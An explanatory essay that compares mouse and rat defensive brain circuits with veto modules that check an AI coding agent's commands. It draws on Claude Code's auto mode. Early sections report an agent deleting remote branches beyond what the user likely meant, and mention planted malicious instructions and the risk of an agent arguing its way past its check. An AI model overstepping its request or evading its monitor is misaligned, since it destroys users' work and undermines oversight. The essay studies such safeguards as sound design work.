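# What layered defensive circuitry in brains suggests about veto architectures for AI agents

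## What a veto module is, and which brain circuits it is compared with

A veto module is a part of an AI system that checks each action another part is about to take and can block it. Developers add veto modules to AI agents, programs that act on their own in software or in the physical world, because training alone does not make an agent's choices reliably safe. Animals have similar circuits below the cortex, the outer sheet of the brain that does much of the planning. These circuits detect danger and can interrupt whatever the animal is doing. Some researchers use them as a model for veto modules.

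When a shadow spreads over a mouse eating in the open, the mouse drops its food and runs for the nest. Biologists imitate the shadow of a diving bird of prey with a looming stimulus, a dark disc that expands on a screen overhead. Yilmaz and Meister (2013), in *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, describe the reaction as innate because it occurs the first time a mouse sees the disc. Some mice freeze instead of running. The mice in that study were only exploring, but the experiments in *Economic and social modulations of innate decision-making in mice* (2026) add a reward of water or sugar water, so that the mouse has something to give up.

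The artificial case comes from Claude Code, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic that writes programs and runs commands for a user. A user asked it to "clean up old branches" (lines of work in a code repository). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which adapts the example from Anthropic's incident log, describes a second model that checks such commands before they run and would block this one.

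### Policy, monitor, veto and override

The *policy* is the learned part of an agent that chooses its actions. In Claude Code, it is the language model that does the programming. A *monitor* is a separate part that watches the policy's actions or internal states and judges them. Some monitors can't block actions. For example, another of Anthropic's checks scans the files and web pages that the agent reads, and if it finds what looks like a planted instruction, it only adds a warning to the text the agent works from. A *veto module* is a monitor that can block an action before it takes effect. It can err by stopping a harmless action (a false alarm) or by letting a harmful one through (a miss).

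An *override* goes further and replaces the policy's action with another one. Blocking a delete command leaves the branches intact, and nothing gets worse while the agent or the user reconsiders. But when a car is closing on a pedestrian, withholding the driver's next command would leave the car rolling forward, so the safety system has to brake. The mouse also needs a replacement action, because a hawk keeps coming if the mouse only stops eating. The mouse's flight is therefore an override, unlike the block on the coding agent's delete command.

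Safety training changes which actions a policy proposes, while a veto module can block a proposed action but leaves the policy's tendency to propose it unchanged. A developer may train a model until it hardly ever proposes a mass deletion and still have nothing in place to stop the deletion when it does. A veto module can help then, but only if it recognises the action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports trials in which models met planted malicious instructions with the extra check switched off, which measure the model's own resistance, and trials with the check on, which measure the model and the check together.

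A separate veto module is appealing because it may not share the policy's mistakes, though this depends on how separate it is. The model that judges Claude Code's commands is also a Claude model, so it would miss an error caused by a misconception both models share.

### The path of a threat signal

In the animal circuit, signals from many senses converge on a few areas deep in the brain, which send commands out to muscles, heart, lungs and glands. Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, calls this a "fan-in/fan-out" architecture and finds versions of it across vertebrates.

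The signal from an overhead shadow first reaches the superior colliculus, a midbrain area that receives input directly from the retina. Its cells represent how threatening a sight or sound is. Their combined activity builds up as a dark shape expands or an alarm call grows louder.

The amygdala, a group of nuclei below the cortex, usually comes next in descriptions of the circuit. It learns which cues predict harm. When a tone and a painful shock arrive together, connections in its lateral part change, and afterwards the tone alone can set off a defensive reaction. The amygdala also takes context into account, but it responds more slowly than the colliculus. Adolphs gives typical delays of 40 to 60 milliseconds for visual responses in the colliculus and 100 to 300 milliseconds in the amygdala of primates, which receives its visual information mostly after the cortex has processed it. Signals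 about a looming shadow can bypass the amygdala by a shorter path, from the colliculus to the midbrain area that commands escape.

The hypothalamus lies below it and regulates the body's internal state. *Lateral hypothalamic glutamatergic inputs to VTA glutamatergic neurons mediate prioritization* (Barbano, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the lateral part as integrating responses related to feeding, drinking, sex and defence. Because this area is involved in both feeding and defence, it is a natural place to look for the switch from eating to fleeing.

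The bottleneck of the hourglass is the periaqueductal grey, or PAG, a column-shaped region around the central canal of the midbrain. It triggers freezing and flight and adjusts heart rate, blood pressure and breathing to match. The ventrolateral part is associated with freezing and a slower heart. In mice, excitatory cells in the dorsal part determine when an escape starts and how vigorous it is (Stempel, Evans and colleagues, 2024, *Tonically active GABAergic neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal gray control instinctive escape*). Adolphs points out that much of what the PAG does is inhibit behaviour. Freezing is the clearest example and the defensive behaviour closest to a pure veto, although it also helps the animal hide.

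An animal can produce complete defensive behaviours without any input from above the brainstem, according to *Brain sites involved in endogenous analgesia* (2026). In an intact animal, however, the prefrontal cortex acts on all of these lower parts. This front part of the cortex is involved in planning and in regulating defensive reactions. *The ecology of human fear* (Mobbs, Hagan and colleagues, 2015) describes a network that links its inner surface with the amygdala, the hypothalamus and the PAG. Adolphs writes that cortical regions "reach down" into the circuits below, some through connections that skip the levels in between. Even the colliculus, the most self-contained of these areas, depends on input from the visual cortex to gate its responses. This wiring would not suit an engineer who wanted a veto module sealed off from the policy. Neuroscientists also dispute whether "layers" is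 the right word for the arrangement.

### How the response changes as danger nears

Which of these areas matters most depends on how close the danger is. In 1988 the psychologists Michael Fanselow and Laurie Lester proposed what is now called the *threat imminence continuum*, a scale of danger with a different kind of behaviour at each stage. Mobbs and colleagues described its four stages.

In the preferred stage the animal is in its nest and nothing threatens it. The pre-encounter stage begins when it leaves to forage. No predator is in sight, but one might appear, so the animal is more alert. Planning is most useful here because the animal still has time to choose a safer patch or a shorter trip. In the post-encounter stage the animal has detected a predator that is not yet pursuing it. It typically freezes, which makes it harder to see and gives it time to gather information. In the circa-strike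 stage the predator attacks, and the animal flees or, if the predator is almost upon it, fights.

The order is not rigid. A rat placed far from a cat will freeze, but it may flee if it has a way out. According to *Adaptation of Threat Responses Within the Negative Valence Framework* (2022), which matches the three stages outside the nest to anxiety, fear and panic, what counts is the psychological distance from contact with the threat, not the distance in metres. A fast predator far away may be psychologically closer than a slow one nearby.

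For most of an animal's day, defence changes the animal's plans, including where it feeds and how often it looks up. Defence takes over behaviour only towards the end of the continuum, so the comparison with an emergency stop describes it only partly.

### Reactions and actions

The neuroscientists Joseph LeDoux and Nathaniel Daw sort defensive behaviour by what produces it. Three of their six categories cover reactions, which a stimulus triggers, and the other three cover goal-directed actions, which the animal chooses for their expected result.

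| Category | What produces it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reflex | An innate link from a stimulus to a limited set of muscles | Startle at a loud noise |
| Fixed reaction | An innate pattern, common to the whole species, that coordinates many muscles | Freezing |
| Habit | A learned response that a stimulus sets off whatever the result | Compulsive handwashing that no longer serves any purpose |
| Action–outcome behaviour | Direct experience that the action prevents harm | Crossing to the other side of a cage when a warning tone sounds |
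| Implicit deliberation | A forecast, made without awareness, from a mental map or model | Finding a new route round a dangerous place |
| Explicit deliberation | A conscious forecast | Changing course on a dark street after noticing a menacing group ahead |

Reflexes are fast; a rodent's startle begins within about ten milliseconds of a sound, and a louder sound produces a stronger startle. Fixed reactions, such as freezing, start more slowly and depend less on the strength of the stimulus. Both are innate, but they can acquire new triggers through Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns that a neutral cue predicts harm. For example, an animal can learn to freeze at a tone it used to ignore.

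Habits are harder to place because they look just like goal-directed actions. Experimenters tell the two apart by making the outcome less valuable, for example by letting an animal eat its fill of the food it gets by pressing a lever. If the animal keeps pressing anyway, the pressing is a habit. In machine learning terms, a habit is "model-free", a response reinforced by past success, while a goal-directed action is "model-based", chosen using a representation of what the action will lead to.

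The reflexes and fixed reactions in this taxonomy roughly resemble a veto module. An animal that has learned to cross the cage at the warning tone is closer to a policy that training has made safe, because avoidance is part of how it chooses and no separate circuit has to intervene. LeDoux and Daw also treat conscious fear as necessary only in explicit deliberation. An animal can freeze without it, so "fear" is a misleading name for what a veto module is supposed to imitate.

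Flight does not fit into a single row. LeDoux and Daw count it among the fixed reactions, whereas *Rapid Spatial Learning Controls Instinctive Defensive Behavior in Mice* (2017) treats the run to a shelter as a goal-directed action. Moving away from a threat can be a simple reaction, but to run towards safety the mouse must know where safety is. This kind of override uses knowledge that the animal gathered while it was calmly exploring.

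### Interrupt, bias and yield

A defensive circuit and a plan can stand in three relations to each other.

The circuit *interrupts* when it stops the plan, as a veto module does when it blocks a delete command. For example, a pedestrian who is talking steps off the kerb, hears a horn and is back on the pavement before finishing the word. Adolphs regards this priority over other behaviour as one of the most basic features of emotion. He credits the idea to Herbert Simon, the economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, who wrote of "interrupt mechanisms".

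It *biases* a plan when the plan goes ahead but the choices within it change. For example, someone once bitten by a dog still walks to work but takes a street without dogs. The nearest counterpart in Claude Code is the warning about planted instructions, which leaves the decision to the agent.

The circuit *yields* when the plan suppresses it, as when a patient giving blood sees the needle coming and holds their arm still. Yielding can also develop slowly, through learning that something is harmless. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London, gives the example of cattle, which once feared people and came to accept them as a source of food and shelter.

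Animals and AI agents differ most in who can make a defense yield. When a patient wants a blood test, the patient's own brain suppresses the urge to pull away. Designers of veto modules try to prevent an agent from overriding its check in this way. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the model that judges its commands, so that the agent cannot argue its way past the check. It leaves that to the user, whose instructions can make an otherwise forbidden action acceptable.

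### How researchers study these circuits

Researchers work out which relation holds in a given case by testing what a group of neurons does, and their methods support different conclusions. Optogenetics makes chosen neurons sensitive to light, so an experimenter can switch them on in a moving animal and see whether they are enough to cause a behaviour when the rest of the circuit is intact. Silencing them with light tests whether the behaviour needs them. Recording shows when neurons become active in relation to a threat or a movement, but not whether they cause what follows. Brain imaging shows which areas become more active in people during a task, but it does not show cause either, and it is too coarse to separate neighbouring groups of cells. Lesion studies show what an animal or a patient can no longer do after losing an area, although damage in patients usually extends beyond that area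 and the rest of the brain may compensate. Barbano and colleagues apply light activation, light silencing, recording and the selective killing of cells to a single pathway in mice, so that one method can fill the gaps left by another.

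## Experiments in mice: how a threat signal interrupts what the animal is doing

A typical escape experiment puts a mouse in an open box with a shelter at one side and a screen overhead. The mouse explores until a looming stimulus appears on the screen. Then it stops, often freezes for a moment, turns towards the shelter and runs. In *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour*, Evans, Stempel and colleagues (2019) divide this sequence into detecting the threat, starting to flee, carrying out the flight and ending it.

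Most animals freeze as soon as they detect a threat, before any attempt to flee. During the pause they can weigh the risk against the food nearby, and they may decide not to flee at all. The biologists Ydenberg and Dill criticised earlier work for assuming that an animal starts to run as soon as it notices the predator. An animal that flees loses food or a chance to mate, so economic models of escape predict that it will wait until the danger of staying outweighs what it would lose by leaving. Hunger shifts this balance. Fasted crayfish, for example, flip their tails to escape an overhead shadow less often than fed ones.

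Some escape circuits allow little such weighing. In fish, the Mauthner cell receives signals directly from a nerve of the inner ear and activates the muscles on the opposite side of the body, so the fish starts to turn within milliseconds. The mouse's path from the eye through the colliculus to the dorsal PAG is also short, but the same disc can make a mouse run on one trial and not on the next. Tiago Branco's laboratory at the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre has done much of the work on this circuit, aiming to find where along the path the decision to run arises.

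### The weak link between colliculus and PAG

Evans, Stempel and colleagues (2018), in *A synaptic threshold mechanism for computing escape decisions*, exposed mice to threats that were more or less conspicuous. The mice fled more often and more vigorously from the more conspicuous threats. Both results fit a simple model in which the brain compares the level of threat with an escape threshold, and escape becomes more likely and more vigorous the further the threat rises above it.

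The team then looked for these two quantities in the brains of freely moving mice, using small head-mounted microscopes that detect light from neurons that glow when active. In the deep layers of the colliculus, the activity of excitatory cells, which make other cells more likely to fire, tracked the salience of the threat and predicted whether the mouse would escape. Excitatory cells in the dorsal PAG tracked only the choice to escape and controlled how vigorously the mouse ran. So a graded estimate of danger becomes a decision somewhere between the two areas.

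A direct connection joins them, but it fails most of the time, according to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Fright and flight* (2018). The researchers inactivated only this connection using chemogenetics, in which a drug acts only on neurons that carry an artificial receptor. They found that escape depends on the connection.

Two effects help strong signals get from the colliculus to the PAG. When impulses reach the synapse, the junction between two neurons, in quick succession, each one briefly makes the next more effective. Colliculus cells also excite one another, which amplifies and prolongs their activity. A cloud's shadow may cause a brief burst of activity that ends before the PAG responds, while a bird that keeps coming closer keeps the colliculus active until the PAG responds.

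The connection in this circuit drops most of its messages, which reduces false alarms but delays the response while the signal builds up. A mouse can usually tolerate the delay because a diving bird takes a moment to arrive. But a coding agent's delete command does all its damage in one step, so a veto module that waited for repeated signs of danger would let it through. The mouse's mechanism is a better model for harms that develop gradually, such as a car drifting towards an obstacle.

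### Inhibition that sets the threshold

An animal also needs to adjust its threshold for fleeing, so that it flees more readily where predators are common and less readily when it is starving. Stempel and colleagues found inhibitory neurons in the dorsal PAG that could do this. These neurons make other cells less likely to fire, and they are active all the time. In slices of midbrain kept alive in a dish, they fired about five times a second, and blocking the signals they receive from other cells did not significantly change that rate. The excitatory cells next to them, which start escapes, were mostly silent (39 of 42). When the researchers activated the inhibitory neurons with light, they detected direct inhibition in 85% of the excitatory cells.

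In moving mice, some of the inhibitory neurons became less active just as an escape began. Others became more active during the escape and peaked when it ended. To test whether these neurons affect escape, the team switched them on or off with light. Activating them during a strong threat cut the average probability of escape from 0.88 to 0.13. Silencing them during a low-contrast threat raised it from 0.28 to 0.78.

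Neither light treatment changed how fast the mice moved while exploring, so the light probably did not just make them sluggish or restless. When the activation ended just as the threat appeared, the mice fled as often as usual, so the effect on the threshold seems to fade almost as soon as the extra inhibition stops.

With more inhibition, the mouse misses more threats but has fewer false alarms, even if the colliculus estimates the danger exactly as before. Because the inhibition acts on the escape cells themselves rather than on one of their inputs, it changes the animal's sensitivity to all threats at once. This control is simple, but it can't be adjusted for one kind of threat alone. A veto module with a single threshold for all actions has the same drawback, since making it stricter about deletions also makes it stricter about everything else. Researchers don't yet know whether mice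 normally adjust their threshold by changing the firing rate of the inhibitory cells, as the experimenters did with light. Stempel and colleagues suggest learned suppression of escape as one case to examine.

The same cells also help to end the flight. When the researchers activated them after a mouse had started running, the mouse often stopped before reaching the shelter. When the cells were silenced, mice tended to overshoot, and the average run grew from 50 to 69 centimetres. An override has to end at the right moment and return control, so its designer has to specify when the danger is over as well as when it begins. Blocking an action doesn't require a mechanism for ending it, because nothing is left running afterwards.

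### Escape cells that need very little input

If most signals from the colliculus fail to get through, it is puzzling that mice escape so promptly and reliably. To find out why they do, Branco's laboratory recorded from inside single PAG cells during escapes. This kind of recording requires sealing a fine glass tube to the cell, and a sudden movement can break the seal. The team therefore held each mouse's head still over a light platform that floated on air and had open areas and a shelter. The mice explored the platform much as free mice explore a larger arena, and they ran to the shelter when a threat appeared.

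The recordings, led by Yaara Lefler, showed cells that stay silent during exploration and fire during escape. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Primed to fire* (2026) reports that these cells need thousands of times less input to fire than cells in other parts of the brain. The team's earlier conference abstract, *Periaqueductal Gray Neurons are All-or-none Threat Gates Modulated by Escape Experience* (Lefler, Fudge and colleagues, 2025), reports that a small number of inputs can make one fire.

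Some PAG cells fired at a threat even when the mouse stayed where it was, which complicated the picture from 2018 because it meant that one active cell does not show that the mouse will flee. The team then used probes to record hundreds of neurons at once in freely moving mice. Flight differed from staying put in how many cells fired, not in whether a given cell fired or how strongly. Each cell behaves roughly like a switch, and the mouse runs when enough of them are on, so one cell firing by mistake does not make it run. The laboratory does not yet know how many cells are enough or what sets that number. Variation in the number of active cells might explain how on-off cells produce more vigorous escapes from stronger threats, but that is a conjecture.

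The escape command from the PAG also doesn't specify the kind of threat. Colliculus cells respond differently to different kinds of threat, but the PAG response was the same whether the mouse heard a threatening sound or saw a threatening shape.

The command may be less uniform than this suggests. *A shared speed encoding model for running and backing away behaviours* (2026) describes two groups of dorsal PAG cells. One receives input from the temporal association cortex and drives running. The other receives input from the colliculus, drives backing away, and can inhibit the first. The experimenters produced these movements by activating the circuits directly rather than by showing the mice a threat, so it is unclear how much the division matters in an ordinary escape.

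The excitability of PAG cells also changes with experience. Lefler, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A biophysical mechanism for changing the threat sensitivity of escape behaviour*, exposed mice to repeated threats and found that the PAG cells stayed closer to their firing point for several minutes, so they needed less input to fire. The mice also fled more readily and vigorously. The researchers traced the change to a local reduction in inhibition, which fits the findings of Stempel and colleagues. A threshold that drops after an attack makes sense if attacks come in clusters. But animals can also learn to stop fleeing from a repeated threat that never harms them.

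### A noise filter followed by a hair trigger

The colliculus and its weak connection to the PAG filter out noise, letting through only strong, lasting signals, and the PAG cells turn whatever arrives into a full response. Branco says the escape cells are quiet "because there's a filter upstream for selecting input". The slice recordings by Stempel and colleagues support this. The excitatory cells stayed silent even after a drug had blocked the inhibition, so inhibition alone does not explain their silence. A slice has lost most of its incoming connections, so the cells have little to respond to.

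With two stages, one can filter out harmless shadows while the other responds fully to a real bird. A single stage with cells that were hard to excite would also filter out the shadows, but it might respond late and weakly to the bird. The trigger stage, the PAG, also converts irregular threat signals into a steady electrical response that keeps the mouse running.

The trigger adds speed and reliability but no accuracy. A false signal that passes the filter can cause a full escape, and the PAG cells are poorly suited to correcting the mistake because their activity no longer differs between kinds of threat. A veto module with this design would block actions quickly, but its protection against false alarms would depend almost entirely on the first stage. A design with a second stage that judged the action again, using different evidence, would differ from the mouse's.

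The colliculus is only one of dozens of areas that send signals to the dorsal PAG. The cortex sends information about what the animal is doing, and the hypothalamus sends information about motivational states such as hunger. Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Presynaptic temporal dynamics flexibly set input weights in the mouse escape circuit*, recorded simultaneously from the PAG and several of these areas and stimulated individual synapses. They found that an input's influence depends mainly on its timing. Cells that fire in rapid bursts, or in synchrony with many others, have more effect, whichever area they belong to.

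Timing matters so much because of the shape of the PAG cells. In most neurons, a signal fades between a distant branch and the cell body, but PAG cells are electrically compact, so a distant input counts about as much as a near one. The brain can then change how much an input counts within moments, without altering any connections. *It's not the wiring that matters. It's the rhythm* (2026), the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's account of the work, reports that the cortex's influence rose and fell in this way when mice faced conflicting motives.

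Some escapes may require the cortex. *An intralayer microcircuit in the temporal association cortex underlies sensory-induced escape* (2026) reports that this part of the cortex is necessary when mice move away from sounds, lights and puffs of air. Those mice started to run about 1.8 seconds after the stimulus and showed no measurable freezing, unlike mice showing the usual, faster reaction to a looming shadow. The finding doesn't show that the faster reaction also needs this area, but it is evidence against the view that the midbrain alone controls all escape.

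### Two deer mice with different thresholds

If the threshold is separate from detection, evolution should be able to change one without the other. *The neural basis of species-specific defensive behaviour in Peromyscus mice* (Baier, Reinhard and colleagues, 2025) describes a likely case in two closely related species of North American deer mice. *Peromyscus maniculatus* lives in dense prairie vegetation and *Peromyscus polionotus* in open fields. The researchers showed laboratory-bred mice of both species looming discs of different contrast, with higher contrast representing a stronger threat.

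| Contrast of the disc | Prairie species: mice that escaped | Open-field species: mice that escaped |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 10 of 27 | 12 of 41 |
| 72% | 24 of 25 | 6 of 28 |
| 100% | 25 of 27 | 22 of 32 |

Both species mostly froze at the faintest disc. At 72% contrast, nearly all the prairie mice fled, while most of the open-field mice did not. At full contrast, the difference in how many fled was no longer statistically significant, but the open-field mice started later, and 73% of those that escaped froze first. The prairie species switched from freezing to fleeing at about half the threat intensity that the open-field species required.

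Poor eyesight in the open-field species could produce the same results, so the researchers checked whether the two species differed in detecting the threat. Cells in the upper layers of the colliculus, which receive signals from the eye, were equally sensitive to contrast in both species. The species still behaved differently when the team counted only mice that had visibly reacted to the disc. A fault in the visual system also would not explain why a threatening sound made 12 of 24 prairie mice escape but 1 of 19 open-field mice. Removing the shelter made little difference, although laboratory mice are more likely to freeze when they have nowhere to hide.

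After showing mice of both species repeated looming discs, the researchers stained their brains for a protein that marks recently active cells. The deep colliculus showed similar activity in both species, but the dorsal PAG was about one and a half times as active in the prairie mice, even when the researchers compared animals with similar colliculus activity or running speed. In recordings, PAG activity closely followed running speed in the prairie species but hardly followed it in the other. So both species detect the threat, and the signal reaches the colliculus in both, but they differ in how the PAG responds. Baier and colleagues therefore attribute the evolved change to the threshold for escape rather than to detection.

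Manipulating the periaqueductal gray (PAG) confirmed its role. Silencing it made prairie mice flee later, with timing indistinguishable from that of the open-field species. Activating it with light made prairie mice speed up.

The same light tended to make open-field mice slow down, which a higher threshold alone doesn't easily explain, because strong enough stimulation should still have made them run. In both species, mice could still escape late while the researchers were silencing the dorsal PAG, so other pathways must be able to start a flight. Baier and colleagues suggest that evolution reduced the fast pathway's role in the open-field species, so that escape depends more on these parallel pathways. This raises the threshold for the animal as a whole, but the change inside the brain looks more like a shift between pathways than an increase in a single value.

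The researchers suggest that the difference may arise because running for cover can save a mouse in dense grass, but in an open field movement attracts attention and freezing may hide the animal better. A veto module could likewise use the same detector in two settings with a different threshold in each, depending on how much harm a false alarm or a miss would do there.

### Freezing, flight and blocking

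All these experiments were done in laboratory arenas, mostly with a disc on a screen and sometimes with a sound. The mice were only exploring when the threat appeared, so they lost little by being interrupted. A disc also never chases the mouse or changes course. Outside the laboratory, the right response can depend on the kind of predator. Frogs flee away from a snake but towards a bat, which takes them under its flight path, according to *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour*. If the PAG's command doesn't specify the threat, some other part of the brain has to steer such an escape. These experiments can't show how it does so, because the disc and the sound both call for the same response, a run to the shelter.

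The dorsal PAG's command is also an override, not a veto. Tsang, Orlandini and colleagues (2023), in *Induction of flight via midbrain projections to the cuneiform nucleus*, followed this command to the next area on the way to movement, a brainstem region involved in locomotion. Freezing, the reaction closest to a block, seems to depend mainly on other cells, because when Baier and colleagues silenced the dorsal PAG in deer mice, escapes came later but freezing hardly changed. This is evidence against treating a block as a milder form of the override, which Tsang, Orlandini and colleagues' observation that weak stimulation of the dorsal PAG produces freezing and strong stimulation produces flight might suggest. The threshold described in these experiments is therefore the threshold for the override.

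## Experiments in animals: how the cortex suppresses and steers defensive reactions

The midbrain circuit can start an escape without help from the cortex. But mice can learn not to flee, and when they do flee they usually run to a place they remember. So a part of the brain that learns and plans can raise the escape threshold, redirect the response or suppress it. An engineer who wanted to copy one of these effects would need to know whether it requires *write access*, the power to change another component's settings or output rather than only supply information it may use. Designers of veto modules try to keep that power from the policy.

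### Learning to ignore a looming disc

Mice that can hide from a looming disc are slow to learn that it is harmless. In *Overwriting an instinct*, Mederos, Blakely and colleagues (2025) found that mice with a shelter within reach often kept fleeing from high-contrast discs through many presentations and several sessions. A likely reason is that a mouse that has run inside never finds out what would have happened if it had stayed. A veto module that blocks every action of some kind has the same problem, because there is no record of what those actions would have done, so its false alarms go unnoticed.

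To speed up the learning, the researchers put a barrier between the mice and the shelter and showed them discs of increasing contrast. Then they removed the barrier and presented six to ten discs at full contrast. The mice rarely fled. The method comes from *Threat history controls flexible escape behavior in mice* (Lenzi and colleagues, 2022), in which mice were shown 24 discs, one every 40 seconds. Afterwards, the 59 mice in that study did not flee in 171 of 177 test trials.

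Mederos and colleagues suspected that this learning depends on the higher visual areas, parts of the visual cortex that combine what the animal sees with information about its surroundings and past experience. They used light to silence these areas at different stages. They also silenced the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus (vLGN), a mostly inhibitory area between the cortex and midbrain that can suppress escape.

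| Area silenced | When | What the mice did |
|---|---|---|
| Higher visual cortex | Before any training | Fled as usual |
| Higher visual cortex | During training | Failed to learn and kept fleeing |
| Higher visual cortex | After training | Still ignored the disc |
| vLGN | After training | Fled again, but only while the light was on |

Silencing the visual cortex after training did not make the mice flee again, so the memory that the disc is harmless must be stored elsewhere. The vLGN is the obvious candidate, because silencing it brought escape back at once. But that result is weak evidence by itself, because the vLGN may restrain escape in all mice, trained or not. Silencing it would then make any mouse flee more readily, even if it stored nothing. Mederos and colleagues acknowledge this, and most of their other experiments address it.

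Activating only the vLGN cells that receive input from the higher visual areas stopped untrained mice from fleeing. Killing these cells before training impaired learning. Killing the vLGN cells that receive input from the primary visual cortex made no difference, although there are more of them.

The team then followed the same vLGN cells over many presentations, until the mice stopped fleeing. Of the cells that responded to the disc, 29% came to respond more strongly and 13% less. Most of the cells that the higher visual areas excite came to respond more strongly, and they kept that stronger response even when the researchers shut off the input from the cortex. This is the best evidence that the change is in the vLGN itself rather than arriving from the cortex each time. The change is also unlikely to reflect movement, because the researchers measured only the first 300 milliseconds after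 the disc appeared, and the mice took about 1.7 seconds on average to start running.

Before learning, other inhibitory cells seem to hold these vLGN neurons back. During learning, endocannabinoids, messenger molecules that the brain produces, weaken that inhibition for a long time, so the vLGN suppresses fleeing more strongly. Drugs that blocked endocannabinoid signalling in the vLGN prevented the learning, but blocking endocannabinoid production did not change how readily untrained mice fled. A drug that imitates endocannabinoids made mice stop fleeing for a long time without any training.

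The higher visual areas also connect directly to the superior colliculus. Silencing that connection during training did not affect learning, while silencing the connection to the vLGN prevented it. So the mouse learns through the cortex's input to the vLGN, which acts as a separate brake.

Sonja Hofer, who led the work, concludes in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Scientists discover brain mechanism that helps overcome fear* (2025) that the vLGN, not the visual cortex, stores the memory. This doesn't rule out a role for other parts of the brain. *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses* reports that mice can learn to ignore a looming disc and later learn to fear it again, and that this depends on the hippocampus, an area involved in memory for places and events. Mederos and colleagues describe the vLGN as probably one part of a larger network. They also used only one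 kind of threat. Stefanos Stagkourakis, a neuroscientist not involved in the study, told The Transmitter (*Subthalamic plasticity helps mice squelch innate fear responses*) that the next step is to try other threats and senses.

### Running to a remembered shelter

Ruben Vale, Dominic Evans and Tiago Branco tested whether mice just run away from a threat or head for safety. They put mice in a round arena with 20 holes around the edge, only one of which led to a shelter. After seven minutes of exploration, a looming disc appeared either directly above the mouse or between the mouse and the shelter. In both cases the mice ran to the shelter in nearly straight lines, even when that meant running towards the disc. They turned their heads before they ran, and in 91.5% of trials they turned in the shorter direction towards the shelter, so they knew where they were going before they started running.

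*Rapid Spatial Learning Controls Instinctive Defensive Behavior in Mice* shows that mice flee to a remembered location. When the researchers rotated the edge of the arena along with its visual and scent cues, the mice ran to where the shelter had been. When they removed a shelter from the middle of the arena, the mice ran to the empty middle, an exposed place they normally avoid, and stopped there. A single visit was enough to form the memory, in one case a visit of only 18 seconds. When the shelter was moved, four of nine mice ran to the new place on the first trial, and all nine did so consistently after about four trials.

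Knowledge of the place also determines whether the mouse runs at all. When the shelter hole was closed, mice shown a slowly expanding disc froze in about 95% of trials and fled in about 5%. Five minutes after the hole reopened, they fled again. A frightening sound made mice run in every trial when they were in the arena but in only 6% of trials when they were already in the shelter, although it was almost as loud there. The researchers write that a perception of safety can "veto" escape, so here the veto acts on the defensive reaction.

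Part of the cortex supplies the direction of escape. *Brain circuit that converts spatial goals to escape actions discovered* (Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, 2022) describes recordings that Branco's laboratory made from the colliculus and the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in orientation. The retrosplenial cortex computes the direction of the shelter relative to the mouse and sends it to the colliculus, which turns the head. Dario Campagner, one of the lead researchers, compares the resulting activity in the colliculus to a compass needle that points to the shelter as the mouse moves. When the team disrupted the connection, frightened mice still ran, but in random directions. In another test, the arena had a second, identical shelter with its entrance closed. The retrosplenial cortex represented both shelters but the colliculus represented only the open one, so the colliculus does not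 simply copy what the cortex sends.

Animals with much simpler brains can also steer their escapes to some extent. According to a review by Evans and colleagues, fish and frogs in open water turn at an angle that depends on where the threat comes from, but near a wall they turn away from the wall, even if that takes them towards the threat.

In mice, the dorsal premammillary nucleus, an area of the hypothalamus, adapts escape to the layout of the surroundings. It connects both to the dorsal PAG and to a part of the thalamus involved in navigation. In *Coordination of escape and spatial navigation circuits orchestrates versatile flight from threats*, Wang, Schuette and colleagues (2021) put mice in a box with a live rat in a harness. The only way out was a ladder in one corner that led to a burrow. Silencing the nucleus made the mice climb the ladder less often, and activating it made them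 climb more often. Neither treatment changed how often they climbed when a toy rat replaced the live one, so the cells did not simply make the mice more inclined to explore.

The researchers also activated these cells with light in boxes the mice had never seen. In an empty box, the mice ran and jumped. When the box contained a rope or a set of steps, they used it to climb out within 30 seconds, without any training. Of seven areas the team activated this way, only this nucleus got mice out of the box with the steps. Activating the dorsal PAG directly did not, so the PAG can trigger an escape, but another area is needed to find the way out.

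The nucleus's two connections play different roles in escape. Mice needed the connection to the PAG for every escape tested. They needed the connection to the thalamus to climb away from moderate threats, but not for the aimless jumping provoked by air with 15% carbon dioxide. That air was the strongest threat, and the mice mostly responded with jumping, the crudest response, even though climbing would have brought longer relief because the carbon dioxide was thickest near the floor.

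### Extinction and the return of fear

Most research on losing fear concerns learned fears, such as when a rat freezes at a tone that was paired with a shock. If the tone then sounds many times without a shock, the rat gradually stops freezing. This is called *extinction*. The rat learns that the tone is now harmless, and this new learning suppresses the fear without erasing it.

Milad and Quirk (2002), in *Neurons in medial prefrontal cortex signal memory for fear extinction*, looked for the new memory formed by extinction in the infralimbic cortex, a small region of the rat's prefrontal cortex. After five pairings of tone and shock, rats froze for 75% of the tone. Extinction, which consisted of twenty tones without a shock, reduced this to 10%. The next day they froze for 35% of the tone, compared with 80% in rats that had not gone through extinction.

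The infralimbic cells did not respond to the tone while the rats learned to fear it, or while the fear faded. They responded only on the following day, and the rats with the largest responses froze the least. To test whether this activity reduces freezing or just accompanies it, Milad and Quirk stimulated the infralimbic cortex just after each tone began, in rats that had learned the fear but had no extinction training. These rats froze for 60% of the first tone, compared with 82% in rats without stimulation. Over the whole session, the figures were 28% and 70%. Stimulation between the tones did not have this effect, which suggests that stimulation did not reduce freezing just by making the rats more active.

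Milad and Quirk proposed that the effect occurs because the infralimbic cortex excites clusters of inhibitory cells in the amygdala, which reduce the output of the central amygdala, the part that drives freezing through the PAG. Stimulation may not be enough to produce the suppression on its own. *Backward conditioning reveals flexibility in infralimbic cortex inhibitory memories* reports that infralimbic stimulation did not help rats during a first extinction session. It helped only after some earlier inhibitory learning about the same cue, for instance from trials in which food came before the cue instead of after it.

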